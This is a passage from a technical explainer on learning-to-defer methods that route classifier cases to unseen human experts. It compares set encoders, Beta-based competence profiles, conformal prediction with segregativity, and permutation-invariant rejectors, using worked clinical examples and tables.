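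The training procedure encourages this shortcut because the network is trained on only ten experts and sees each of them many times, with fresh context sets and cases throughout. Drawing a new simulated expert at every training step would take no extra work and would better match the theory, which assumes an endless supply of experts. But it would be less realistic, because a hospital has a limited number of doctors on record.

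*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* repeated the comparison in 2025, again with five familiar and five new experts. Its simulated experts were always right on a set number of classes and always wrong on the rest. The models learned largely from synthetic expert answers, generated from a small number of original ones. The table gives the change in system accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, compared with a classifier working alone, which gets 76.3% right.

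| Classes each expert knows | Average-expert model | Fine-tuning | Set encoder | Set encoder with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | −11.8 | −12.3 | −0.9 | −3.6 |
| 5 of 10 | −3.8 | −4.1 | +4.4 | +4.9 |
| 8 of 10 | +9.3 | +9.4 | +12.9 | +12.7 |

The set encoder outperformed the average-expert model at every level of expert skill. Fine-tuning the average-expert model did not improve it, except on traffic signs, where system accuracy rose from 90.2% to 91.6%. Attention made little difference except with the weakest experts, where it reduced performance. This is consistent with the superclass test, because the skills of the experts in this experiment followed class boundaries, so there were no finer differences for attention to detect.

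With the weakest experts, every method did worse than a system that never defers. The best possible deferral rule would never do worse, since it defers only when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. Part of the loss may come from the classifier, which can become less accurate when it is trained jointly with a rejector. The set encoder greatly reduced the harm from unhelpful experts but didn't remove it.

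Most later work on unseen experts started from the set encoder. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* argues that these methods perform poorly with experts from outside the training population because the methods rely on shortcuts tied to particular classes.

### What adaptation costs

Tailor and colleagues timed the methods on the superclass task, using one graphics card.

| Method | One pass through the training data | Prediction for 5,000 cases |
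|---|---|---|
| Average-expert model | 40.48 s | 9.83 s |
| Fine-tuning | 40.48 s | 248.38 s |
| Set encoder | 148.90 s | 14.57 s |
| Set encoder with attention | 163.33 s | 15.11 s |

Fine-tuning looks 17 times slower than the set encoder at prediction, but the gap depends on how often the expert changes. The evaluation drew a new expert and a new context set for every batch of eight cases, so the system had to fine-tune 625 times. If fine-tuning accounts for all the extra time, each adaptation took about 0.38 seconds. A clinic that fine-tunes once when a doctor starts her shift would hardly notice the delay. The difference matters more for a service that sends each case to whoever is free, although the service could store a fine-tuned last layer for each person.

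Each training pass takes nearly four times as long with the set encoder, so the 100 passes in this experiment take about four hours instead of one. A hospital does this training only once, and the extra time is small compared with the work of collecting the experts' answers.

Adapting once per shift assumes that the doctor's skill stays the same throughout the shift. Tailor and colleagues recommend recent demonstrations for this reason, and they named experts who change after training as the next problem to study. Mou and colleagues studied this problem in 2026 with a recurrent network, which carries a summary from one case to the next. After each deferred case, the network receives a signal for whether the expert was right, if someone has checked her answer. It reuses the last signal until the next deferred case. The method tracks changes in an expert whose answers were in the training data,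 so it does not replace a context set for a new expert. A clinic with new doctors who also get tired during a shift would need both kinds of adaptation.

### When there are no demonstrations

Some experts will arrive without a context set. Fine-tuning needs no special provision for them, because without data to learn from, the system keeps using the average-expert model. The set encoder has no such default. As Tailor and colleagues replaced more of the context sets with zeros in a CIFAR-10 test, the classifier kept more cases, and with all of them replaced, the system almost stopped deferring.

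Whether this was safe depends on the overlap probability, and the paper's figure of 0.95 conflicts with its description of the experts as highly diverse. In the instructions for their code, Tailor and colleagues write that 0.1 gives specialised experts and 0.95 gives near-identical ones. The results also suggest that the experiments used 0.1. The classifier handled more than 90% of the images even when every context set was present, and the axis for expert accuracy on deferred images is marked from 20% to 80%. With an overlap probability of 0.95, experts would be right on 96% of all images, however difficult, so their accuracy would be above that range and the classifier would defer far more images to them.

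When the overlap probability was 0.1, the encoder's behaviour was close to ideal, because the best rule without a context set would defer only when the classifier's highest probability was below 0.27. With ten classes, few images produce a highest probability that low.

This agreement doesn't carry over to better experts. For these simulated CIFAR-10 experts, the average chance of being right is 0.19 + 0.81p, where p is the overlap probability. When p is 0.6, the average is 0.68, and the best rule defers every image on which the classifier is less than 68% sure. When p is 0.95, never deferring would get 88% of images right with the classifier assumed above, and always deferring would get 96%. Tailor and colleagues don't report what the encoder does with zeros in those populations, so it might have learned to defer more or might still keep nearly every case.

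In a hospital, the average doctor may well be better than the classifier on difficult cases. If so, letting the classifier keep all of those cases because a new doctor has no record would be the riskier choice. For a doctor with no record, Tailor and colleagues suggest either a separate average-expert model or a model that fills in the missing answers. The average-expert model is simpler, and training it requires only the answers the hospital has already collected for the set encoder.

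## Can a new expert be described by counting right and wrong answers?

A set encoder describes an expert with 128 numbers that neither a doctor nor an engineer can interpret, and it has no dependable default for someone without a record. Strong and colleagues instead use a competence profile, which records an estimate of how often the expert is right on each class and how uncertain that estimate is. Both come from counting the expert's right and wrong answers in the context set, so there is no encoder to train. The method first appeared in February 2025, and the same five researchers revised it for a 2026 conference under the title *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*.

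### An accuracy estimate for each class

Suppose doctor C joins the clinic and her context set includes 15 moles, of which she recognised 13. Her raw accuracy on moles is 13/15, or 0.867, but a doctor whose true accuracy is 0.75 could easily get the same result by luck. The profile therefore represents her true accuracy as a probability distribution. It starts from a prior, which describes what is known before any of her answers are counted. Under a uniform prior, every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

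The uniform prior belongs to the Beta family of distributions, whose two parameters work like counts of right and wrong answers. It is Beta(1, 1). If the context set has n cases of a class and the expert got t of them right, a prior of Beta(α, β) becomes

Beta(α + t, β + n − t).

This updated distribution, the posterior, has mean and standard deviation

μ = (α + t) / (α + β + n) and σ = √[ μ(1 − μ) / (α + β + n + 1) ].

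The posterior for doctor C's accuracy on moles is Beta(14, 3), with a mean of 14/17 = 0.824 and a standard deviation of 0.090. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean gives a lower confidence bound of 0.734. Under this posterior, there is about an 84% chance that her true accuracy is above the bound. Subtracting a larger multiple of the standard deviation would give a more cautious bound.

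| Correct diagnosis | Doctor C's right answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 13 of 15 | 0.824 | 0.090 | 0.734 |
| Melanoma | 4 of 5 | 0.714 | 0.160 | 0.555 |
| Keratosis | 3 of 6 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Any class with no demonstrations | none | 0.500 | 0.289 | 0.211 |

The profile is already enough for a simple deferral rule. If doctor C is equally accurate on all cases of a class, her chance of being right on a new image is her mean accuracy on each class, weighted by the classifier's probability for that class:

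Σ over y of P(y | x) · μ_y.

For the lesion from the first section, this is 0.62 × 0.824 + 0.30 × 0.714 + 0.08 × 0.500 = 0.765. The classifier's own chance is 0.62, so the system should defer. The calculation doesn't use the standard deviations, because a doctor whose accuracy is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9 has the same chance of being right on the next case as one whose accuracy is known to be 0.8. Strong and colleagues do use them, because they train a rejector that takes part of the profile as input and want it to be cautious about deferring to experts with short records.

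### Using the expert's own estimate

A new expert may have no context set but still know roughly what she is good at. Strong and colleagues let an expert's self-assessment set the prior. A standard way to do this is to treat the self-assessment as equivalent to a chosen number of cases. Suppose doctor C says that she recognises 95% of melanomas, and the clinic counts this as ten cases. The prior is then Beta(9.5, 0.5), and her estimated accuracy is 0.95 before she has answered any cases. After the five melanomas in the table, the posterior mean is 0.90, compared with 0.714 under the uniform prior.

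Demonstrations eventually outweigh the prior, but a typical context set may be too small for that. Suppose she is right on only 60% of melanomas. If her context set has 20 melanomas, the average per class in the HAM10000 experiments, and she gets 12 right, the prior based on her own claim gives an estimate of 0.717, while the uniform prior gives 0.591. Even the lower bound, 0.636, is above her true accuracy, because the formula treats her ten imaginary cases as real evidence. The estimate would fall to 0.607 after 500 melanomas with 300 right, but no clinic would ask for that many.

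A hospital that has kept records could choose the weight more carefully by checking how closely earlier doctors' self-assessments matched their results. It could also centre the prior on these doctors' average accuracy, so that a newcomer without demonstrations would be treated as an average expert.

### Training without the expert's answers

The usual deferral losses need to know whether the expert got each training case right. Strong and colleagues avoid collecting those answers by calculating a substitute from the profile. Let k be the class on which the expert's mean accuracy is highest, and L_k her lower bound on that class, or zero if the bound is negative. For a training case with correct answer y, the loss in *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* is

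−log p(y | x, z) − w · log p(defer | x, z),

where w is L_k if y is the expert's best class and 0 if it is not. This is Mozannar and Sontag's loss with w in place of the indicator c. The training images need correct diagnoses, but the expert has to answer only the cases in her context set.

Doctor C's best class is moles. During training, each mole pushes up the defer output with a weight of 0.734. Melanomas and keratoses don't push it up at all, even though she gets most melanomas right. One more correct answer could change her best class. If she had recognised the fifth melanoma too, her mean for melanoma would be 0.857, and melanoma would replace mole. Only melanomas would then push up the defer output, with almost the same weight (0.733), based on just five cases.

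The derivation from the second section shows what this loss teaches a sufficiently flexible network. Averaged over the possible diagnoses, the loss for one image is

−Σ over y of P(y | x) · log p(y | x, z) − L_k · P(k | x) · log p(defer | x, z).

At its minimum, the class outputs are proportional to P(y | x) and the defer output to L_k · P(k | x), so the system defers when

L_k · P(k | x) ≥ the largest P(y | x) over all classes y.

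This is the best rule for an imaginary expert who is right with probability L_k on her best class and always wrong on every other class. Such an expert can't help the classifier. If she recognises only moles, she can be right only when the lesion is a mole, and the classifier can get all of those cases right by answering "mole" itself. The inequality gives the same result, because L_k is below 1 when the context set is finite, so the left side is smaller than P(k | x), which can't exceed the largest class probability. A network that minimised this loss exactly would therefore never defer under the usual comparison of outputs. For doctor C and the lesion, the left side is 0.734 × 0.62 = 0.455, which is below 0.62, although her estimated chance of being right is 0.765.

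The outputs could still be useful for ranking cases under a deferral budget, which is how Strong and colleagues evaluate their method. But at the minimum of the loss, the ranking can tie cases where deferring helps with cases where it hurts. Whenever the classifier's top class is the expert's best class, the defer output is exactly L_k times the highest class output, regardless of the classifier's confidence. Suppose another image gets 0.99 for mole and 0.01 for melanoma. It ties with the lesion, even though deferring it to doctor C would lower the chance of a right answer from 0.99 to about 0.82, while deferring the lesion would raise it from 0.62 to 0.765. Real networks stop short of the minimum, so they may break such ties in a helpful way, but the loss doesn't train them to do so.

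### Experts who are good at several things

Crediting an expert with one class suits narrow specialists better than doctors who are good at everything. Suppose there are seven equally common diagnoses, and two doctors each have a context set with 20 cases per diagnosis. The specialist gets all 20 right for one diagnosis and everything else wrong. The generalist gets 18 right for her best diagnosis and 16 right for each of the others. The table gives the defer term's average weight over the training cases, calculated in three ways.

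| How training credits the doctor | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Her actual answers | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Lower bound, best class only | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Lower bound, every class | 0.13 | 0.70 |

The generalist is right almost six times as often as the specialist, but training on the best class alone gives her slightly less credit. This loss never rewards the rejector for using her skill on the other six classes, even if the rejector's input includes her full profile.

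The last row shows a simple alternative, in which w is the expert's lower bound for the training case's class. It needs no more answers from the expert, because the profile already contains every bound. At the minimum of this loss, the system compares the classifier's highest probability with the sum of P(y | x) · L_y. For doctor C and the lesion, this sum is 0.648, which is above the classifier's 0.62, so the system defers. The alternative is still cautious because it uses lower bounds instead of means, and it might defer too little to doctors with short records.

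Strong and colleagues tested experts with several specialities, using the method of Tailor and colleagues as the baseline, but they published the results only as a graph. Experts with a few strong classes are also an easier case than true generalists, because their best class still distinguishes them from experts with other strengths.

### A set of plausible diagnoses

Another way to use simple counts is to leave out the trained rejector. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit start with an already trained classifier and use conformal prediction, a statistical technique, to turn its probabilities into a set of plausible labels. The classifier answers if the set contains one label, but if it contains several, the case goes to the expert who is best at telling those labels apart.

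The set comes from a calibration sample of labelled images that the classifier was not trained on. With the simplest scoring rule they tried, the procedure works as follows.

1. For each calibration image, compute a score equal to one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A high score means that the classifier found the correct label implausible.
2. Choose a tolerated error rate, say 10%, and find the threshold that about 90% of the scores don't exceed. With 1,000 calibration images, this is the 901st smallest score. Suppose it is 0.75.
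3. For a new image, keep every label whose score would be at most 0.75, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.25.

The lesion's set contains mole (0.62) and melanoma (0.30) but not keratosis (0.08), so the system defers.

Conformal prediction guarantees that the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time if the calibration images and the new ones are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source in random order. This is an average over all images, though. The correct label could be in 95% of the sets with several labels but only 85% of the sets with one. The guarantee therefore doesn't ensure that the classifier is right 90% of the time when it answers alone, which is what a clinic would most want to know.

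Lowering the tolerated error rate makes the sets larger, so experts get more cases. Raising it usually has the opposite effect, but with this scoring rule it can leave some images with no plausible label. If the threshold were 0.35, a label would need a probability of at least 0.65, and the lesion's set would be empty. Bary and colleagues treat such an image as highly ambiguous and send it to the expert with the best overall accuracy. They also tried scoring rules that add up the probabilities from the most likely label downwards. Under those rules, an empty set usually means that the classifier is very confident, so they keep its answer.

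### Choosing the expert who can separate the labels

Bary and colleagues choose an expert using a measure they call segregativity. They take the expert's assessment set, a context set with equal numbers of cases from each class, and keep only the cases where both the correct label and the expert's answer are in the set of plausible labels. Segregativity is the expert's accuracy on the remaining cases, or zero if none remain.

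Suppose doctors F and G have each diagnosed 20 lesions of each kind. Each cell below shows how many times the doctor answered mole, melanoma and keratosis, in that order.

| Correct diagnosis | Doctor F's answers | Doctor G's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mole | 16, 3, 1 | 17, 1, 2 |
| Melanoma | 4, 15, 1 | 1, 16, 3 |
| Keratosis | 1, 1, 18 | 6, 5, 9 |

Doctor F is right on 49 of 60 lesions and doctor G on 42, so F is the better diagnostician overall. For the lesion whose plausible labels are mole and melanoma, only the first two rows and the first two numbers in each cell count. F has 31 right answers out of 38, a segregativity of 0.82. G has 33 out of 35, or 0.94, so G gets the case. If all three labels were plausible, the whole table would count, and F would get the case with 0.82 against 0.70. The method therefore tends to choose generalists when the set of plausible labels is large and specialists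 in those labels when it is small.

Choosing G for the lesion is sensible, because she got 33 of the 40 moles and melanomas right and F got 31. But discarding answers outside the set can hide serious mistakes. A doctor might call 15 of 20 moles and 15 of 20 melanomas keratoses and get the other ten right. Her segregativity would be 10/10, so she would be chosen ahead of G despite being right on only a quarter of these lesions. Requiring the expert to choose from the plausible labels would reduce the problem. Bary and colleagues don't include this requirement in their method, though they cite work by Straitouri and colleagues in which it made experts considerably more accurate.

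Segregativity also ignores how plausible each label is. A doctor who recognises every mole but calls 40% of melanomas moles scores 0.80, and so does one who recognises every melanoma but calls 40% of moles melanomas. On the lesion, where a mole is about twice as likely as a melanoma, the first doctor's chance of being right is at least 0.80 and the second's is at least 0.67. The weighted sum of profile means would distinguish the two doctors.

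The method also does not compare the expert with the classifier on the case in hand. If doctor B is alone on duty, a lesion with two plausible labels still goes to him, even though the classifier is more likely to be right. Bary and colleagues address this indirectly by choosing the tolerated error rate that gives the highest system accuracy on 700 images with known expert answers. A pool of weak experts would therefore lead to a setting that defers less. But when B replaces a better doctor, the old setting is no longer right, and finding a new one requires more of B's answers. A new assessment set immediately updates which expert is chosen, but it does not change how many cases are deferred.

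### Accuracy and labels in the conformal tests

Bary and colleagues tested the method on two datasets, with three standard image networks as classifiers. CIFAR10-H contains labels from 2,571 people, who each labelled 200 CIFAR-10 test images and were right 94.87% of the time on average. For HAM10000, they simulated nine experts with accuracies from 14.29% (random guessing among seven classes) to 80%. They compared the method with four rules trained for a fixed list of experts. For each network, the table shows the most accurate of these four, which was always a version of the rule by Verma and colleagues. It also shows the share of cases that each system deferred.

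| Images and network | Classifier alone | Best trained rule | Share deferred | Conformal method | Share deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-H, ResNet-18 | 91.68% | 99.62% | 100% | 99.22% | 49% |
| CIFAR10-H, VGG-11 | 91.35% | 99.63% | 100% | 99.47% | 61% |
| CIFAR10-H, DenseNet-161 | 93.15% | 99.64% | 100% | 99.29% | 64% |
| HAM10000, ResNet-18 | 81.15% | 89.15% | 15% | 89.58% | 39% |
| HAM10000, VGG-11 | 81.69% | 90.16% | 12% | 90.02% | 37% |
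| HAM10000, DenseNet-161 | 83.85% | 90.21% | 7% | 90.82% | 32% |

The best single expert was right on 98.95% of the CIFAR10-H images and 80.58% of the HAM10000 images. The conformal method did better than both that expert and the classifier in all six tests, so combining them helped. On CIFAR10-H, it came within half a percentage point of the best trained rule and left a large share of the images to the classifier, while the trained rule sent every image to people. Which method is better depends on what an expert's time costs.

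On HAM10000, the accuracies are too close to rank the methods on two of the three networks, since results varied by up to 0.87 points between runs. The conformal method also used 2.5 to 5 times as many expert diagnoses as the trained rule. Bary and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers. The trained rule's classifier was trained for another 50 passes through the data, which made it roughly four to five percentage points more accurate on its own. A clinic could also use a better classifier with the conformal method, which would then probably need fewer expert diagnoses.

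The saving in labels was measured on CIFAR10-H. The conformal method used 1,500 answers per expert, 800 for the assessment set and 700 for choosing the settings. Bary and colleagues then trained the rule by Verma and colleagues on between 2,000 and 50,000 answers per expert and estimated how many it would need to reliably overtake the conformal method. It needed at least 17,196 when it started from an untrained classifier, so the conformal method used 91.3% fewer. It needed at least 11,407 when it started from the same trained classifier as the conformal method, a saving of 86.9%. The second comparison is fairer because a hospital that could use the conformal method would already have a trained classifier.

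Both figures compare the method with rules that have to learn each expert from scratch, so they don't show a saving over the set encoder, which used 50 demonstrations to describe a new expert on CIFAR-10. Bary and colleagues also kept the pool of experts the same throughout each test. Their method makes it easy to add an expert, but they didn't measure how accuracy changes when one joins and the tolerated error rate stays the same.

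### When cases of the same class differ

The competence profile and segregativity both assume that an expert is equally good at all cases of a class. Bary and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention hate speech detection as a task where a trained rule can use other information, such as a post's dialect. Suppose half of the harmless posts on a platform are in a dialect. One moderator correctly clears 95% of the harmless posts in standard English and 65% of those in dialect, and a colleague has the opposite strengths, so each clears 80% overall. A rule that recognised the dialect could send each post to the right person and reach 95%. Both counting methods would describe the two moderators identically and reach 80%.

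Ignoring differences within a class loses less accuracy when only one moderator is available. If the classifier clears 70% of either kind of harmless post, the best rule sends the moderator only the posts in the variety she knows well and gets 82.5% right, compared with 80% for sending her everything. The loss is therefore largest when the system has to choose between experts, which is the main purpose of segregativity. The competence profile has the same weakness when a system uses it to choose between several doctors.

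A more common difference is that some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose a doctor is right on 95% of clear moles and 60% of unusual ones, and one mole in five is unusual. Her accuracy on moles is 88% overall, so her profile suggests deferring an unusual mole that the classifier has a 65% chance of getting right, even though her own chance is only 60%. The context set makes her look too accurate because it consists mostly of clear moles, whereas the classifier mostly needs help with unusual ones.

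Strong and colleagues' method has nothing to correct this mistake. Its training loss uses only the class of each training case and the expert's profile, not which moles doctors miss, so the rejector can't learn that some moles are hard for all of them. A set encoder can learn this because it trains on experts' answers to individual cases. The conformal method can partly correct the mistake using its 700 tuning images. If deferring ambiguous images lowers accuracy on the tuning images, tuning will favour a setting that defers fewer. Tuning can't correct the choice of doctor in the same way, since segregativity still treats every mole alike.

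Bary and colleagues argue from their results that an expert's accuracy on each class is enough in many practical settings. The CIFAR10-H comparison supports this only weakly. People had labelled only the test images, so Bary and colleagues generated the experts' answers for the training images by sampling from the mistakes people made on each class. A generated expert was therefore as likely to mislabel an ordinary cat as an oddly posed one. The trained rules had no differences in difficulty within a class to learn from, so the test couldn't show the main advantage they might have had.

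## Do the rules still work for experts unlike those seen in training?

A competence profile ignores differences within a class, but it can describe a new expert whose strengths no training expert had. For example, a clinic can count a new expert's correct answers on keratoses even if it has never employed a keratosis specialist. A set encoder, however, learns from the training experts which features of a context set matter, so it may fail with an out-of-population expert, whose pattern of strengths none of them had.

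### Training on some specialists and testing on others

Strong and colleagues tested this with simulated experts, training the deferral methods on experts who specialised in some classes and evaluating them with experts who specialised in others. A clinic would face the same situation if all its past doctors had specialised in moles or melanomas and it then hired a keratosis specialist.

They averaged accuracy over all deferral budgets. If S(b) is system accuracy when the system defers a share b of the cases, and D(b) is the expert's accuracy on those deferred cases, the two averages are the areas

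∫₀¹ S(b) db and ∫₀¹ D(b) db.

The table shows accuracy averaged in this way for out-of-population experts at an overlap probability of 0.2, which makes them sharp specialists.

| Images | Learned encoder | Competence profile | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Blood cells | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| Liver tumours | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.16 |

Averaged over all budgets, the learned encoder scored about the same as the average-expert baseline, so using the demonstrations brought almost no benefit and did little harm with these experts. The average could still hide gains at some budgets and losses at others.

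At an overlap probability of 0.8, the gap between the encoder and the profile nearly closes, as one would expect from the way the experts are simulated. Suppose a laboratory sorts blood cells into eight equally common types, and its classifier is right on 90% of each. The expert is always right on one type and is right on the others with the overlap probability. The table compares three orders in which a system could hand cells to her. For simplicity, it assumes the system can order cells by their true type but can't tell which ones the classifier got wrong.

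| Cells deferred | System area, overlap 0.2 | Expert area, overlap 0.2 | System area, overlap 0.8 | Expert area, overlap 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her speciality first | 0.644 | 0.508 | 0.873 | 0.877 |
| In random order | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.863 | 0.825 |
| Her speciality last | 0.556 | 0.206 | 0.852 | 0.802 |

Every difference between the rows is a quarter as large at 0.8 as at 0.2. The expert's advantage on her own type falls from 80 percentage points to 20, and misjudging her does proportionally less harm.

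Misjudging experts lowers system accuracy much more when several are on duty and the system also chooses among them. Suppose the laboratory has one specialist for each of the eight types, with an overlap probability of 0.2. If the system sends each cell to the specialist in the classifier's top class, the specialist is right on 92% of the cells. If it picks a specialist at random, the specialist is right on only 30%. The area for system accuracy is 0.91 in the first case and 0.60 in the second, a much wider range than one expert can produce in this example.

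### Rules tied to particular classes

The 2025 comparison doesn't show why the encoder failed, because the two methods differ in several ways. The 2026 version, *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, proposes that the cause is how existing methods give the network its signals, with each class always in the same position. For example, the first number in a list of accuracies might always be for moles and the third for keratoses. The network can then learn a separate rule for each position, and the rule for keratoses gets no useful training if none of the training experts was good at them.

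Take a clinic with three diagnoses and two kinds of training expert. Mole specialists are always right on moles and right 20% of the time on melanomas and keratoses. Melanoma specialists are always right on melanomas and right 20% of the time on the other two. To estimate an expert's chance of being right, the rejector should again weight her accuracies by the classifier's probabilities. But at least two other rules give exactly the same estimates for all the training experts:

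- Use her accuracy on moles and melanomas, but treat her accuracy on keratoses as 0.20, since it never had any other value.
- Look only at her accuracy on moles. If it is 1, treat her as a mole specialist, and if it is 0.20, treat her as a melanoma specialist.

Training can't distinguish between these rules, however many answers the clinic collects from such experts. Suppose a keratosis specialist now joins the clinic. She is always right on keratoses and right 20% of the time on moles and melanomas. She sees two patients. For the first, the classifier gives probabilities of 0.10 for mole, 0.30 for melanoma and 0.60 for keratosis. For the second, it gives 0.30 for mole, 0.62 for melanoma and 0.08 for keratosis.

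| Rule | Estimate for the probable keratosis | Estimate for the probable melanoma | Actual chance of a right answer, averaged over both patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use all three accuracies | 0.68, so defer | 0.26, so keep | 0.65 |
| Treat keratosis accuracy as 0.20 | 0.20, so keep | 0.20, so keep | 0.61 |
| Look only at mole accuracy | 0.44, so keep | 0.70, so defer | 0.43 |

The rule that treats keratosis accuracy as fixed makes no use of the new doctor's skill. It gives the same estimate, 0.20, for every patient she could see, so it can rank cases only by how unsure the classifier is. A system that behaved like this would do about as well as one with no information about her strengths, which fits the encoder's results in the 2025 test. The rule based only on moles does worse than never deferring, because it wrongly classes her as a melanoma specialist and sends her the wrong patient.

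A single keratosis specialist in the training data would have ruled out both shortcuts. Training with experts who cover more specialities is therefore another remedy. It requires no change to the network, but it may be hard to achieve. Tailor and colleagues used ten training experts in their experiments. If the specialities of ten experts were drawn independently, an average of 1.5 of the seven lesion types and about 12 of the 43 traffic signs would have no specialist. Even some new experts from the same population would then have strengths that the network had never learned to use.

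### Why class names shouldn't matter

One way to detect such a shortcut is to rename the classes. Suppose the clinic swaps the words "mole" and "keratosis" everywhere: in the classifier's output, the correct diagnoses and the doctors' answers. The keratosis specialist is now a mole specialist on paper, and her first patient has a 0.60 probability of "mole". The rule that treats keratosis accuracy as fixed now estimates her chance of being right as

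0.60 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.68,

so it defers. Before the swap, it kept the case. The doctor and the photograph are the same, and only the labels have changed.

The best rule can't behave like this. It compares a sum over all the classes with the classifier's largest probability, and neither depends on the names or order of the classes. This property is called permutation invariance. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* proves that its own method has the property and that standard population encoders generically lack it. "Generically" means, roughly, that an encoder could have it only for special settings of its weights. Training could still bring an encoder close to one of those settings, for instance if the training experts covered every speciality evenly.

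### An input without class names

The method picks two classes from the competence profile: the classifier's top class for the current case and the class on which the expert's estimated accuracy is highest. It gives the rejector six numbers for these two classes, but not their names.

Doctor C, whose best class is moles, can serve as an example. Her patient is the probable melanoma from the table above, with probabilities of 0.30 for mole, 0.62 for melanoma and 0.08 for keratosis. The rejector would receive these numbers:

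| What the rejector receives | Value |
|---|---|
| Classifier's probability for its top class | 0.62 |
| Classifier's probability for the expert's best class | 0.30 |
| Expert's mean accuracy on the classifier's top class | 0.714 |
| Variance of that estimate | 0.026 |
| Expert's mean accuracy on her best class | 0.824 |
| Variance of that estimate | 0.008 |

The proof that renaming leaves these numbers unchanged is short. Let π be any renaming, so that class y becomes class π(y). Write p for the classifier's probabilities, μ for the expert's mean accuracies and v for their variances, and add a prime to each after the renaming. Each value moves with its class:

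p′(π(y)) = p(y), μ′(π(y)) = μ(y) and v′(π(y)) = v(y).

Let t be the classifier's top class and k the expert's best class. The largest probability used to be at t, so after the renaming it is at π(t), and the new top class is t′ = π(t). In the same way, the new best class is k′ = π(k). Reading the values at these classes gives

p′(t′) = p′(π(t)) = p(t) and p′(k′) = p′(π(k)) = p(k),

and the same step works for the means and variances. All six numbers are therefore unchanged. Since the defer score depends only on them, it is unchanged too. So is the highest class score it is compared with, because renaming moves that score to another label without altering its value. The decision must then be the same as before.

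The argument holds only if t and k are unique, and small context sets often produce ties. Suppose a doctor correctly identifies five out of five moles and five out of five melanomas. With a uniform prior, both classes have the same estimated accuracy, and many programs would choose whichever comes first in the list. For the patient above, the second number would be 0.30 if the program chose mole and 0.62 if it chose melanoma, so reordering the list could change the decision. Choosing the tied class with the higher classifier probability would avoid this, unless those probabilities are also tied.

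With this input, the rejector can learn from the clinic's mole specialists how to treat a keratosis specialist. When the classifier gives 0.60 to keratosis and the new doctor is always right on keratoses, the rejector receives nearly the same numbers as it did in training when the classifier gave 0.60 to mole and a mole specialist was on duty. The variances also match if the two doctors have equally long records on their specialities. The rejector can't use either of the shortcuts above, because no position in the input stands for moles or keratoses.

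### What the six numbers leave out

The rejector's input describes the expert's accuracy on at most two classes, which is sometimes too little to make the right decision. Suppose the classifier assigns probabilities of 0.55 to mole, 0.40 to melanoma and 0.05 to keratosis. Two doctors are each right on 80% of moles, and their context sets contain the same number of moles. One is right on 75% of melanomas and keratoses, and the other on only 10%. Mole is both the classifier's top class and each doctor's best class, so the rejector receives identical numbers for both doctors. But one doctor has a 0.78 chance of being right and the other a 0.49 chance, compared with the classifier's 0.55. The system should therefore defer to the better doctor and keep the case when the other is on duty, but no rejector could do both with this input.

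Permutation invariance doesn't require this loss of information. The weighted sum of profile means is also unchanged by renaming, and it would distinguish the two doctors, so it could be added as a seventh input. The simple rule that compares this sum with the classifier's highest probability needs no training experts, so it avoids the problem of experts unlike those seen in training. It would still need reliable probabilities from the classifier and a reasonably accurate profile.

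### Renaming a class is not the same as changing an expert

The proof covers a change of labels throughout the system. But hiring a keratosis specialist after years of mole specialists changes only the class the doctor is good at, while the classifier and the patients stay the same. Invariance helps here by letting the rejector reuse what it learned about moles, which works only if the same is true of keratoses.

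Real classes can differ in ways that matter for deferral. Suppose the classifier is right 62% of the time when it gives 0.62 to mole, but only 45% of the time when it gives 0.62 to melanoma. The doctor on duty is right on 55% of each kind of image. Her best class is keratosis, to which the classifier gives the same small probability in both cases. If her records on moles and melanomas are also the same, the six numbers are identical for both kinds of image, so the rejector has to treat them alike. With equal numbers of each, keeping all the images gives 53.5% accuracy and deferring them all gives 55%. A rejector given the class names could keep the moles and defer the melanomas, which would give 58.5%.

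The best rule is still permutation invariant when it uses the true class probabilities. But the classifier's estimates are wrong by different amounts for different classes, so the class name helps predict the error. Recalibrating the classifier separately for each class would remove much of this advantage. Without recalibration, a method that uses class names could do better with familiar kinds of expert, even if it does worse with unfamiliar ones.

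Many changes in an expert can't be described as renaming, because renaming moves accuracies from one class to another without altering them. If the training experts were right 100%, 20% and 20% of the time on the three diagnoses, renaming can produce a specialist in any of the three, but not a generalist who is right 70% of the time on each. It also can't produce a specialist whose accuracy on her best class has fallen to 80% because she is ill. Given enough demonstrations, the competence profile would describe both doctors correctly. But the rejector would have to extrapolate to combinations of accuracies that never occurred in training, and the proof doesn't guarantee that it will extrapolate well.

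The 2025 test moved specialities from some classes to others, which is the kind of change that an input without class names handles best. The large gaps in its results are therefore good evidence about new specialists of a familiar type. They are weaker evidence about new experts who are less skilled than the training experts, more evenly skilled, or good at only part of a class.

### Medical images and real annotators

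The 2026 experiments used medical images and ImageNet-16H, a set of photographs labelled by real people. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* reports that the new method consistently generalised better to unseen experts than the alternatives. The paper also reports that the method did better with out-of-population experts and needed fewer annotations.

ImageNet-16H uses real people, whose strengths are unlikely to be exact rearrangements of one another, so an advantage there suggests that the method also helps with changes the proof doesn't cover. That advantage doesn't show whether class-specific shortcuts were the main problem, because the method also replaces the learned encoder with counts and trains the rejector with a different loss. Either change could improve transfer. Using counts, for example, leaves fewer weights to fit to a small number of training experts.

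A sharper test would keep the profile and the loss but give the rejector the accuracies and the classifier's probabilities class by class, in a fixed order. If shortcuts are the cause, this version should do about as well as the six-number version with experts from the training population, but clearly worse with specialists in other classes. If it did equally well with both groups, most of the benefit would come from the profile or the loss.

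## How many demonstrations and labels are needed?

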